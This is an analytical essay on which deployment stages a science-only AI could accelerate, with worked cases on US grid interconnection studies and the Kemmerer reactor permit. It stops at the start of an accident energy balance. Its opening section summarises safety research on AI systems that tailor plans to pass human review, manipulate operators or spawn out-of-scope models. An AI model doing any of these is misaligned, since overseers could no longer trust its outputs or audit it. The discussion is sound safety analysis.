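# Which Later Stages of Deployment a Science-Only AI Could Speed Up

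## What a science-only AI is and how the later stages can be sorted

A science-only AI is an AI system that its developers train and use only for mathematics, science and engineering, and keep from modelling human minds or behaviour. The idea comes from AI safety research, the field that studies how to stop powerful AI systems from causing harm. The closest existing systems are narrow programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Researchers who favour the idea have in mind a more general system that could design a reactor or a drug at least as well as a good team of specialists, while knowing next to nothing about how people think.

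The later stages of deployment are the safety tests, licences, grid connections, trials and construction that come between a working design and its use at a scale that changes outcomes. This interval is called the time-to-impact. Some of the work in these stages is calculation, which should suit a science-only AI well. Much of the rest is waiting, or dealings with people that such a system is built to stay out of. How much time it could save depends on the mix of work, which differs from stage to stage. The six cases considered here are connecting a power plant to the US grid, producing the safety evidence for a new nuclear reactor, winning approval for a long-distance power line, predicting whether a drug candidate is toxic, checking whether an antibody drug can be manufactured, and running a clinical trial.

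### Why leave people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the main argument. Ramana Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. A human model here is any part of a system that predicts what people will think, want, approve or do. One example from the post is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Many plans for safe AI rely on human models because human wishes are hard to write down and easier to learn from what people say, do or approve. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on systems that don't use human models.

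Their main reason is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows little about people. Suppose engineers ask a powerful AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and metrics. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it also has a detailed model of what reviewers approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to the reviewers, in which case their judgement is no longer an independent audit.

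As an invented example, suppose half of all candidate plans are good, and every good plan looks good to the reviewers. If one bad plan in ten also looks good, a plan that passes review is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If knowledge of the reviewers lets nine bad plans in ten look good, the probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%, barely above the 50% for a plan that hasn't been reviewed.

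Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Engineers who repeatedly reject bad plans, debug the system and try again are still selecting for output that gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this selection less worrying because it happens between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its reviewers every time it runs.

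The other main reason is manipulation. Hiding an activity from overseers or persuading an operator is far easier with a good psychological model of the people involved, so a programming error in a system with such a model could have much worse consequences. The post also describes two more speculative worries. A detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts of its own, though the post describes the added risk from the second as small.

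*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Garrabrant restated the point about manipulation as a point about inspection. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might teach people to tell from a system's internals whether it was thinking about physics or about humans. But it seemed hopeless to distinguish a system that models its overseers for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them, so Garrabrant preferred to rule out human models altogether if a limit had to be set. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and was much more hopeful about oversight in general. Shah also doubted that the protection would last, because a vastly more capable science system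 with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the humans around it and could do so quickly. Even Garrabrant put only a small (though "non-negligible") probability on such systems being enough to save the world, but that was the standard the two were discussing, and it is much harder to meet than shortening the time from invention to use.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, made the idea more concrete under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside a model, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger pointed out that this could fail because a model that stays within its subject could still create other models that do not.

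Both proposals came with doubts about how useful such an AI would be. Hubinger wrote that confinement to STEM problems could massively limit what an advanced AI is good for, and that a STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, since its own safety comes from not thinking about humans. But Hubinger also listed protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses as possible benefits, any of which might be worth more than everything other kinds of AI could offer. This comparison covers the size of the benefits but not how long they take to arrive, which can matter most for a cure.

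Kumar and Garrabrant's position faces a more basic difficulty. Somebody has to turn a vague aim ("a good transit system") into an exact task, which requires knowledge of what people want. Under their approach, people, or other systems without human models, must first convert useful work into "well-specified, human-independent tasks". They did not claim to know how far that conversion can go.

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is pursuing a different kind of restriction with its Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that the system would have no goals of its own and few means of acting, but would be free to predict anything, including human behaviour. Narrowing a system's subject matter is a separate safeguard, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses for systems that do act, such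 as one that operates a drug-discovery robot.

### Three readings of the ban

"No human models" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in what they would cost.

The mildest reading forbids models of human minds. The system may read papers that people wrote and use data that people generated, but it may not predict what anyone thinks, wants or will do. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes almost this: an AI that its designers keep from modelling minds beyond some approved level of detail, but that is still extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. Models of the human body are allowed, because the arguments from auditing and manipulation are both about values, thought and behaviour, and a model of how the liver breaks down a drug does not help a system fool a reviewer. The ban does cover predicting whether a patient will remember to take the drug.

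Under a stricter reading, developers would also have to remove data on human behaviour, even where nobody intends to model a mind. They would remove clinical trial dropout rates and hourly electricity demand, which reflects when people wake, cook and switch on the heating. They could keep measurements of steel, weather and blood chemistry.

The strictest reading removes human-written text as well. One argument for this comes from Fornasiere and colleagues, who note that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model trained on their text learns how people pursue goals along with the facts. (Their own remedy keeps the text and labels each claim with its source.) Kumar and Garrabrant likewise expected an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to pick up models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But such a system could not read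 a textbook, a patent or a safety standard. It would have to learn science from measurements, simulations and formal mathematics, and somebody would have to translate every engineering problem into that form. Hubinger's phrase "abstract" problems partly supports this reading, although it is unclear from the description of STEM AI whether a chemistry paper counts as one.

The strict readings are attractive because people can enforce them by controlling the data. A ban on models of minds is harder to enforce. Arbital lists as one requirement a reliable way to notice whenever the system starts to model a human, even indirectly, through something humans have partly affected. No one knows how to do that for a large system that has read the scientific literature. A commenter on the same page doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and thought that a system that becomes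 dangerous once it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it anyway.

From here on, "science-only AI" means a system under the mildest reading, the ban on models of minds, unless a stricter one is specified. This reading favors the technology because it assumes that the ban can be enforced and leaves the system the whole scientific record.

### A test for sorting tasks

The phrase "well-specified, human-independent tasks" suggests a way to sort the work in a later stage. A science-only AI can take on a task if people can both specify it fully and check the answer without predicting what a person will think or do. If they can't do both, the AI can't take on the task, at least until someone narrows it.

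Predicting the temperature of a reactor's fuel in the hour after a pump fails passes both halves of the test, because the geometry, materials and heat output specify the problem, and experiments or independent codes can check the result. Finding the power-line route that landowners will resist least fails both, because the problem and its answer both concern how people will react. Some tasks pass only one half. For example, a request for a safety report that the regulator will accept may come with an exact list of required contents, but judging whether the regulator will accept it means predicting a person's decision. The task passes if the request is instead for a report that contains the listed calculations with no errors in them.

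That sort of trimming is often possible, but it shifts work to people. If an engineer asks for the cheapest route that stays 300 metres from every house and crosses no wetland, the search involves only geometry and cost. But someone has to choose the 300 metres first, perhaps after a long argument at a public meeting. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an "Engineer AI" that would only design engineering devices and prove safety properties for them, and even this system includes a component for discussing the requirements with its user. With a science-only AI, people would have to finish that discussion first and give the system the result.

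The test gives the same result whether or not people will read the answer or live with its consequences. A cooling calculation, for example, does not depend on the regulator who will review it, though the review does. Tasks are harder to sort when they are otherwise technical but have a forecast of human behaviour hidden in their inputs, such as the passenger numbers in a transit plan. A section after the six cases covers these implicit human models.

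### Four kinds of time

Work passes the test, and counts as technical, if people can check its result against physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics without asking what anyone wants. The rest of a project's schedule can be sorted by what determines how long each part takes.

| Kind of time | What sets its length | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | The speed of analysis | Simulating a fault on the grid; predicting how a molecule binds |
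| Physical waiting time | A process in the world | A dosing study in animals; an ageing test; construction |
| Procedural clock | A law, an agency rule or a tariff (a grid operator's binding terms of service) | A fixed period for public comment; an annual application window |
| Human-facing work | Persuading, consulting, bargaining or obtaining a decision | Agreeing terms with landowners; an ethics committee's vote |

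Others have divided the stages differently, in ways that matter for a science-only AI. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide biomedical research into nine tasks, one physical (running the experiment) and eight mainly cognitive. They count ethics approval and permits as cognitive, though they call this the most human-centred process of all. That grouping is reasonable for an AI that can deal with people, but for a science-only AI it hides the important distinction, since the dose calculations in an application are technical and the committee's decision is not. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, similarly puts verification and regulation in a single category, which covers both proving that something works and convincing a regulator of it. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed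 up science (yet)* comes closest to the division used here. It describes the bottlenecks of biomedical research as physical (mice that must age before they yield data), institutional (approvals and data agreements that take months) and human (scientists who need years of training).

Some delays are hard to classify. If an agency has 60 days to respond and always uses all 60, the delay is a procedural clock. If it has no deadline and its staff deliberate for two years, the delay is human-facing work. Physical time can also be hard to judge, because some laboratory time is spent on handling or an inefficient method. Better engineering can shorten that time, though robots cannot make a mouse age faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a robotic chemistry system that made a library of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, and an automated materials laboratory that reduced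 a heating step of two to six hours to ten minutes. Their upper estimate for physical tasks with far more advanced AI is a 25-fold acceleration, but they warn that irreducible biological constraints may keep real projects well below that.

### The critical path and the speed-up formula

A project takes as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Shortening a step outside that chain saves no time. Because many steps run side by side, adding up the hours of technical work in a project would give a misleading answer.

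Suppose a power project needs 6 months of engineering studies and 12 months of talks with local communities. They start together, and 18 months of construction follow once both are complete, so the project lasts 30 months. An AI that did the studies in an afternoon would not shorten the project, because construction would still have to wait for the talks. If the studies instead took 15 months, they would be on the critical path and the project would last 33 months. Doing them instantly would save only 3 months, because construction would then have to wait for the talks.

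For steps that do follow one another, a short formula gives the gain. Let f be the technical share, the fraction of time on the critical path that is technical work, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds that work up. A project of length T then takes (1 − f)T for everything the AI leaves alone, plus fT/s for the part it accelerates. Dividing the old length by the new one gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

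Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer.

In a ten-year project with f = 0.3, three years are technical work and seven are not. Doubling the speed of the technical work (s = 2) shortens the project to 8.5 years, a speed-up of about 1.18 times. A tenfold acceleration shortens it to 7.3 years (1.37 times), and a hundredfold one to 7.03 years (1.42 times). Even with unlimited s, the project would still take seven years (about 1.43 times), so s = 10 already gives nearly all of the possible gain.

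Duraisamy also guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation down, so the formula gives the same ceiling of about 1.4. For pure mathematics the guess is 90%, which allows a tenfold speed-up. Both shares are rough and refer to AI in general; a system that must stay away from people could address the same share or less. Blekhman gives an example from biomedical research with a smaller gain. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

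Very large values of s are plausible for some tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues report one system that completed cycles of purely computational research in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks by the traditional route, and they put the upper limit for cognitive tasks at around 100-fold. The eight senior biomedical researchers they interviewed were more sceptical, particularly about designing and running experiments. This disagreement has only a small effect on the total length of a project. At f = 0.3, the difference between a tenfold and a hundredfold acceleration is about three months in ten years, whereas an error of 0.1 in the technical share moves the final date by up to a year. It is therefore more important to estimate f accurately in each of the six stages.

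The formula holds only if no parallel step becomes the bottleneck. In the 33-month project above, the engineering studies are 15/33 of the critical path, so the formula gives a total of 18 months if they become instantaneous, when the true figure is 30. The formula also assumes that the remaining time is fixed, but Duraisamy concedes that the proportions could change as AI improves, and people can change them too. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To work that fast, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. If similar reorganisation cut the seven non-technical years in the earlier example to three, the technical share would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and unlimited speed in the technical work would then halve the new total.

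## Connecting a power plant to the US grid

A new power plant in the United States can't deliver electricity until the transmission grid's operator has studied its effect on the network and signed an agreement to connect it. Until then, the project waits in an interconnection queue. At the end of 2025, US queues held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of proposed generation and storage, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The country's existing power plants have a total capacity of only about 1,320 GW, according to the laboratory's previous annual survey, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025).

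Most of the evidence here comes from three regional grid operators: MISO, which covers 15 Midwestern and Southern states; PJM, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Illinois; and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve their rules.

### From request to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a 90-megawatt (MW) solar farm in MISO's territory. The developer files a request with technical data, a deposit and proof that it controls the site. MISO checks the application and then studies it with the other requests in the same cycle, a group called a cluster.

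MISO's schedule has three study phases, according to *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025). In Phase 1, which should take about 100 days, MISO works out which parts of the network the cluster would overload and gives each developer a preliminary estimate of the cost of fixing them. Some developers then leave. Phase 2 (about 105 days) repeats the study for those that remain and adds a more detailed study of the equipment needed. Phase 3 (about 60 days) produces the final results. The parties then have about 108 days to negotiate and sign an interconnection agreement, the contract that sets what the developer pays and how the plant must operate. The whole schedule comes to 373 days, but MISO's cycles have been taking three to four years.

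After signing the agreement, the developer has to obtain permits, financing, equipment and a buyer for the power, and then build the plant. The grid's owners have to build any upgrades. Nationally, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time from request to operation was more than five years in the regions with data. Rand and colleagues found that a typical plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008, although they had completion dates for only 72% of operating projects.

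These durations cover only projects that were not withdrawn. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn.

### What the studies calculate

The basic calculation is a power flow. It takes the output of every plant and the demand at every node of the network at one moment, and finds the voltage at each node and the power on each line. Operators can't choose which line the power takes. It spreads over all the available paths, and more of it flows where the reactance (roughly, the line's opposition to alternating current) is low. Engineers often screen a network with a simplified version, the DC approximation, in which the flow from node i to node j is

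flow = (θi − θj) / x

Here x is the line's reactance and θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each node, or how far the voltage wave there is ahead of the wave elsewhere.

As an invented example, take a network with three nodes. The 90 MW solar farm is at A, a proposed 60 MW wind farm from the same cluster is at B, and a city at C uses 200 MW. Identical lines join A to B, B to C and A to C, and each can safely carry 100 MW. When the two new plants run at full output, older plants in the city turn down to 50 MW, so 150 MW has to reach C from outside. Set θC to zero and choose units in which x = 1. The power leaving each node must equal what the plant there produces:

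at A: (θA − θB) + θA = 90

at B: (θB − θA) + θB = 60

The solution is θA = 80 and θB = 70, so the line from A to C carries 80 MW, the line from B to C carries 70 MW, and the line from A to B carries 10 MW. Every line is within its limit.

A grid also has to survive the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The N-1 test checks this by repeating the power flow calculation with one of the grid's N elements missing. If the line from A to C fails, all 90 MW from the solar farm must travel through B. The line from B to C then carries 90 + 60 = 150 MW, which is 50% above its limit. The cluster fails the test even though nothing is overloaded in normal operation. A second line between B and C would fix this and also cover the loss of the existing one.

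A real planning model can have tens of thousands of nodes, and engineers repeat the N-1 test for several conditions, such as a summer peak and a period of light demand. They also run two other kinds of study.

A short-circuit study examines faults, such as a line touching the ground, in which current surges far above normal. Circuit breakers must interrupt that current, and each has a limit. If a fault at a substation could draw 38,000 amperes and the breakers there can interrupt 40,000, a new plant that adds 3,000 would require new breakers.

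A stability study models how the network behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. During a nearby fault, a conventional generator can't export much power, but its turbine keeps driving the rotor, which speeds up. In the simplest model, M × (angular acceleration) = (mechanical power in) − (electrical power out), where M measures the rotor's inertia. If the electrical output drops to zero, the rotor moves ahead of its normal position by an angle proportional to the square of the fault's duration. Past a certain angle, the generator falls out of step with the grid. Solar farms and batteries have no such rotor, so engineers have to simulate their control software instead.

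All of this is technical work, because physics determines whether a line overloads. The demand forecasts that go into the model are an exception, covered in a later section. Specifying the studies also takes some judgement. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, observe that choosing which studies to run on which state of the network, and assessing the results against the rules, is harder than the computation. Grid operators' manuals already set out many of those choices.

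### What software can already do

MISO has automated part of this work with a program called SUGAR (Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables), from the Pittsburgh company Pearl Street Technologies. SUGAR adds project data from MISO's application database to the planning model. It runs a DC screening, checks the results with the full alternating-current equations and selects upgrades by rules that MISO and Pearl Street wrote together. It then divides the costs, adds the upgrades to the model and checks that the overloads are gone. None of these steps requires a model of anyone's mind, so SUGAR is a narrow example of what a science-only AI would do more generally.

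The best-known result comes from a letter that FERC commissioner David Rosner sent to grid operators. He wrote that one application had taken 10 days to reproduce a manual study of a large cluster that originally took nearly two years, with "largely similar results". He cited a March 2025 MISO presentation on SUGAR. Westphal, a manager at MISO, describes a benchmark against the Phase 1 study of the 2021 cycle, in which SUGAR matched more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had found. This is probably the same exercise. If so, the 10 days covered only one phase of the process from request to agreement. The 99% figure also measures only agreement on problems, and two programs that find the same overload can still choose different upgrades, with different bills for the developers.

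MISO uses SUGAR for the early part of the process. It used SUGAR to run the Phase 1 analyses for the 2022 cycle, and also planned to use the new automation on the 2023 cycle. According to MISO's report on the 2022 Phase 1 study, the study covered only steady-state analysis, which examines power flows but not the seconds after a fault.

The studies outside SUGAR's Phase 1 role also look possible to automate. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory connected AI agents to PSS®E, a simulation program the industry uses. Given one written request, an agent loaded a test model of the Texas grid, simulated a 0.3-second fault, and extracted the voltage and frequency at ten generators. This was a proof of concept, and they did not systematically repeat the runs.

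Huang and colleagues offer much broader evidence, although they built the system that performed best. In November 2026 they combined eight published sets of power-system problems into 519 tasks, on networks of 4 to 9,241 nodes. They scored the answers and checked each system's records to see whether it had run the right study on the right network. Their system, Grid Studio, passed 516 tasks and took a median of 13.9 seconds per task.

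| System | Mean score | Median time per task | Passes on the 109 tasks above 2,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 13.9 s | 108 |
| Power-Agent | 99.4% | 16.8 s | 106 |
| Codex CLI | 99.4% | 21.6 s | 90 |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 22.0 s | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol without tools | 40.8% | 58.2 s | 0 |

The top scores were close. Codex CLI, a general coding agent, came within half a point of a specialised product, so single studies of this kind are no longer a serious obstacle for AI. The model without tools did badly because it had to solve the network equations itself, whereas the agents could use ordinary numerical software.

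A full connection study links many such tasks on a larger network. Huang and colleagues tested an agent on one later step, designing upgrades, in five cases. When the agent could call an optimiser, its upgrades cost 33–67% less on average than those it designed alone, and both versions cleared every overload the projects caused. Cheaper upgrades could also save time if fewer developers withdraw because of the bill. All these agents run on general language models that have learned a great deal about people, so they aren't science-only systems, though the tasks themselves would suit one.

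SPP has the best record with automation tools in actual use. It studied 340 GW of requests in two years, which Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* attributes to a more efficient process and automation tools. It is unclear how much of the gain came from software, and SPP did not start a 2025 cluster. PJM uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, for the more modest job of helping staff review large volumes of application data. PJM has not yet measured an effect, but said in *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted* (2026) that it would evaluate the tool during its current cycle, which runs until 2028.

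### Why MISO's queue stayed slow

MISO's queue dates kept slipping, even with software said to do a two-year study in ten days. The 2022 cycle began in March 2023, and MISO didn't finish Phase 1, which should take 100 days, until July 2025. Westphal credits SUGAR with getting it finished at all. By April 2026 MISO had announced further delays for the 2022, 2023 and 2025 cycles, as RTO Insider reported in *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again*.

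Some of the delay came from adopting the software. MISO delayed its 123 GW 2023 queue cycle into early 2025 while it found out whether Pearl Street's software could help, according to RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help*. It then skipped the 2024 cycle while it automated its studies. Delays like these should fade once the software is adopted.

Other causes of delay will continue after the transition. MISO's schedule for earlier cycles lists the reasons for individual delays. Several were due to the difficulty of building a model for so many projects, which better software should ease. Others occurred because Ameren, a local grid owner, was late with its part of the work, or because a project withdrew after MISO had finished a restudy. According to Westphal, withdrawals mattered most, because late dropouts from the 2019–2021 cycles forced MISO to redo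 studies and stopped it from processing the later cycles.

The three-node network shows how one project's withdrawal can change what another owes. Suppose the second line from B to C costs $30 million, and the rules divide the bill in proportion to each project's contribution to the overload. The solar farm pays $18 million and the wind farm $12 million. If the wind farm withdraws, only 90 MW needs to reach the city, the existing lines can carry it after any single failure, and the solar farm owes nothing. MISO has to rerun the study to determine this.

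A withdrawal can also raise costs for the remaining projects. Suppose a 30 MW battery is added at B, so that the three projects together send 180 MW to the city. The solar farm's half of the upgrade cost is $15 million. If the wind farm withdraws, the remaining 120 MW still overloads the line, so the upgrade is still needed and the solar farm's share rises to $22.5 million. The solar farm's developer may then withdraw too, in which case the battery needs no new line. Withdrawals also affect later cycles, because MISO builds the models for those cycles on top of the projects and upgrades from earlier ones.

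Foley & Lardner's *MISO Updates Interconnection Rules* (2017) explains that MISO adopted its three-phase process that year largely because of unplanned restudies after projects had left the queue. A fast program makes each restudy quicker (Rosner's letter mentions vendors' reports of cuts from weeks or months to days or less), but it can't predict which projects will leave next. According to a question-and-answer document from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2025), Pearl Street designed its MISO deployment to copy the official process, so it doesn't consider uncertainties that this process leaves out. Pearl Street offers separate software for exploring the effects of withdrawals. A science-only AI could calculate the consequences of every possible combination of withdrawals, but predicting which withdrawals will happen would require modelling the developers.

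### Speculative requests and who pays

Many developers file requests for projects they may never build, because a study is the surest way to learn what a connection will cost. Suppose a site with a cheap connection is worth $5 million to a developer, and each candidate site has a one in ten chance of having one. A request is then worth $500,000 on average. If it costs less than that in fees and forfeited deposits, the developer should file for ten sites, even if it can build only one plant.

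Faster studies make speculative requests more attractive, since developers get results while their land options and equipment prices are still valid. More of these requests mean larger models, more withdrawals and more restudies, which could use up some of the time the software saved. FERC raised a similar concern in May 2025, when it voted 2–1 to reject MISO's first plan for a fast track. Certrec's *FERC Rejects MISO Plan to Speed Generation Interconnection* quotes the reason, which was that the plan set no limit on how many projects could enter, so the fast track could have ended up with a long queue of its own. MISO has since introduced a limited-term version.

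Speed could also discourage speculation if it lets developers learn the likely cost before they apply. PJM already publishes its network models so that developers can estimate their impact and decide whether to continue. With good enough software, they could test a hundred sites themselves and apply for the best one. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. Grid operators tightened their entry rules at about the same time as they adopted automation, so the data can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes.

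Those rules address speculation directly. FERC's Order 2023 required grid operators to study requests in clusters and give priority to projects that are ready. It raised the deposits developers can lose, required them to control 90% of the site when they file, and introduced penalties for operators that miss study deadlines. In the example above, an expected loss of $600,000 per request would make filing for all ten sites unprofitable. MISO added its own withdrawal penalties and a cap that limits each cycle to 50% of a study region's historical peak demand, with some exemptions. Westphal (2024), in *MISO Interconnection Updates*, presented the cap as a way for MISO to meet its deadlines. FERC accepted the cap in January 2025, and Louisiana's utility regulator and others have challenged it in court.

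PJM's queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), after PJM changed its rules and closed the queue to new requests while it worked through the backlog. PJM then accepted 715 projects with about 200 GW of capacity into the first cycle under the new rules. But deposits screen out developers who are short of money as well as those who aren't serious, and a serious developer can still receive an upgrade bill that nobody could have predicted.

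The division of costs is therefore a source of delay in itself. Clean Air Task Force's *Right on Queue* says that most developers must pay the full cost of network upgrades up front, and argues that this discourages new and cheaper generation. In Texas, developers and transmission companies split the initial cost. The dispute is partly about fairness. In the three-node example, the second line would also make the city's supply more reliable, so the developers can reasonably argue that the city's customers should pay part of the cost. The customers can reply that nobody would need the line without the new plants. Software can use a power flow to calculate each project's contribution to an overload and divide the costs by whatever rule people choose, as SUGAR does, but the calculation can't determine which rule is fair.

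Some operators now plan upgrades for many projects at once. MISO and SPP agreed on a shared $1.7 billion set of lines along their border, which Duane Morris reports should allow 28 to 53 GW of new capacity to connect. That is roughly $32 to $61 per kilowatt. In March 2026, FERC approved SPP's plan to combine its long-term grid planning with its connection studies, according to OK Energy Today's *FERC approves SPP grid planning overhaul* (2026). If developers know the costs earlier, fewer should drop out late.

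MISO also changed its rules to reduce the backlog. On 20 November 2026 FERC approved MISO's plan to speed up the studies for its older cycles, as Howland reported in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026). MISO had said that about 125 GW of projects would otherwise face delays. By then MISO had been using SUGAR for well over a year, and in May 2026 it had told FERC that advanced software was producing results "in record quick time" (MISO, 2026). The software may well have been that fast, but MISO still needed new rules to clear the queue.

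Other grid operators show some signs of progress. MISO, SPP and the operators in California and Texas each signed a record volume of agreements in 2025. But in June 2026 the trade group Advanced Energy United found no evidence yet that requests were moving through the process faster, according to Howland's *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (2026). Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the effects of Order 2023.

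### After the agreement, and the technical share

More than 40% of projects withdraw after signing an agreement, and many others are delayed. In October 2025, MISO had 404 units, totaling 59.2 GW, with signed agreements that weren't yet running. PJM has 51 GW of generation with signed agreements, but says that developers aren't building many of these projects at all and that state permits and supply-chain backlogs are slowing others. Faster grid studies wouldn't shorten the wait for equipment such as transformers.

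The steps sort as follows.

| Step | Main kind of time | What a science-only AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the application window | Procedural clock | Nothing |
| Checking applications and building the model | Technical work, with some waiting for data from grid owners | Most of the checking and modelling |
| Phase 1, 2 and 3 studies | Technical work | Nearly all the calculation |
| Developers' decisions to stay or leave | Human-facing work | Supply accurate costs sooner |
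| Restudies after withdrawals | Technical work that a human decision sets off | The calculation, but not a forecast of who leaves |
| Choosing a rule for dividing costs | Human-facing work | Calculate the results of each proposed rule |
| Negotiating the agreement | Human-facing work | Supply the technical terms |
| Permits, financing and a buyer for the power | Human-facing work | Technical documents only |
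| Equipment delivery and construction | Physical waiting time | Some savings from better design |

The durations give a rough range for the technical share. Suppose a project needs three years to reach an agreement and two more to start operating. If only the 265 days in MISO's schedule for the three study phases count as technical, the share is about 15% of the five years, and even instant studies would make the project only about 1.2 times as fast. If everything before the agreement except the 108 days of negotiation counts, the share is about 54%, and the project could be at most about 2.2 times as fast. The 54% is too high because it includes late data, developers' decisions and the effects of withdrawals, which are not calculation. The 15% is too low because manual studies ran far past the schedule. MISO's engineers needed nearly two years for a study that SUGAR reproduced in 10 days.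 Some of that time was probably spent waiting for other people, but a large part must have been work that software can now do. A share of about a third seems a reasonable guess, and making that part instant would cut the five years to a little over three.

Even that saving assumes that the studies remain the step that holds up the project. Developers can work on permits, financing and equipment orders while they wait in the queue, so projects that are slow to get those would save less time.

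## Producing the safety evidence for a new nuclear reactor

Before a company can build a new nuclear reactor in the United States, it has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, that the plant can run safely. The company's safety evidence consists of accident simulations, risk estimates, test results, and documents that trace each claim to its support. Most of this is physics and engineering, which should suit a science-only AI, but some has to come from experiments that take years.

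The example here is Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 in Wyoming, which TerraPower officially began building in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The reactor will produce 345 MW of electricity, and tanks of molten salt will store heat so that the plant can temporarily deliver up to 500 MW. Liquid sodium, rather than water, will cool the core. The sodium stays close to atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe is less dangerous than in a water-cooled reactor, but it can burn in air and react with water or concrete.

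### From first talks to a permit

TerraPower says it worked with NRC staff for more than four years to get its permit (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming nuclear power plant receives federal approval for reactor construction*). The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) describes the early part of that work. Before filing the full application, TerraPower sent the staff white papers and topical reports on single technical questions, and the staff assessed whether the application was ready to file. Some questions were still open at filing, and the staff reviewed 13 topical reports alongside the application.

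The later dates come mainly from the NRC's *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| 21 May 2024 | The NRC accepts the application for detailed review |
| February 2025 | Staff finish a draft safety evaluation and identify gaps |
| August 2025 | NRC managers, lawyers and an advisory committee start reviewing the evaluation |
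| October 2025 | Staff issue the final environmental impact statement |
| 1 December 2025 | The NRC announces the final safety evaluation |
| 4 March 2026 | The Commission authorises the permit |
| 9 March 2026 | Staff issue the permit |

The whole process took a little over 23 months from filing. The environmental review ran alongside the safety review and ended sooner, so it didn't lengthen the process. The NRC had allowed 26 months for its review and cut that to 19 in July 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to review TerraPower’s construction application within 19 months* (2025). It then finished the safety evaluation a month early. The staff did not mention AI when explaining the speed, instead crediting a dedicated core team, heavy use of audits, shorter write-ups, and having the agency's lawyers read only some of the chapters.

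The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but not run it. To run it, TerraPower must apply separately for an operating licence and submit the final design. The staff have not approved the safety of any particular design feature, because TerraPower didn't ask them to at this stage. TerraPower expects to complete construction by 28 February 2031, about nine years after the talks with the NRC began. That date may already be in doubt. The lead contractor, Bechtel, left in September 2026 after the companies failed to agree on terms for the next phase, and TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October (Meadows 2026, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*).

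### Simulating an accident

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. An hour after shutdown, this decay heat is still about 1% of full power. Kemmerer's core produces 840 MW of heat at full power, so roughly 10 MW would remain. An accident simulation has to show that the plant can remove this heat even if the pumps have stopped.

The simplest version is an energy balance:

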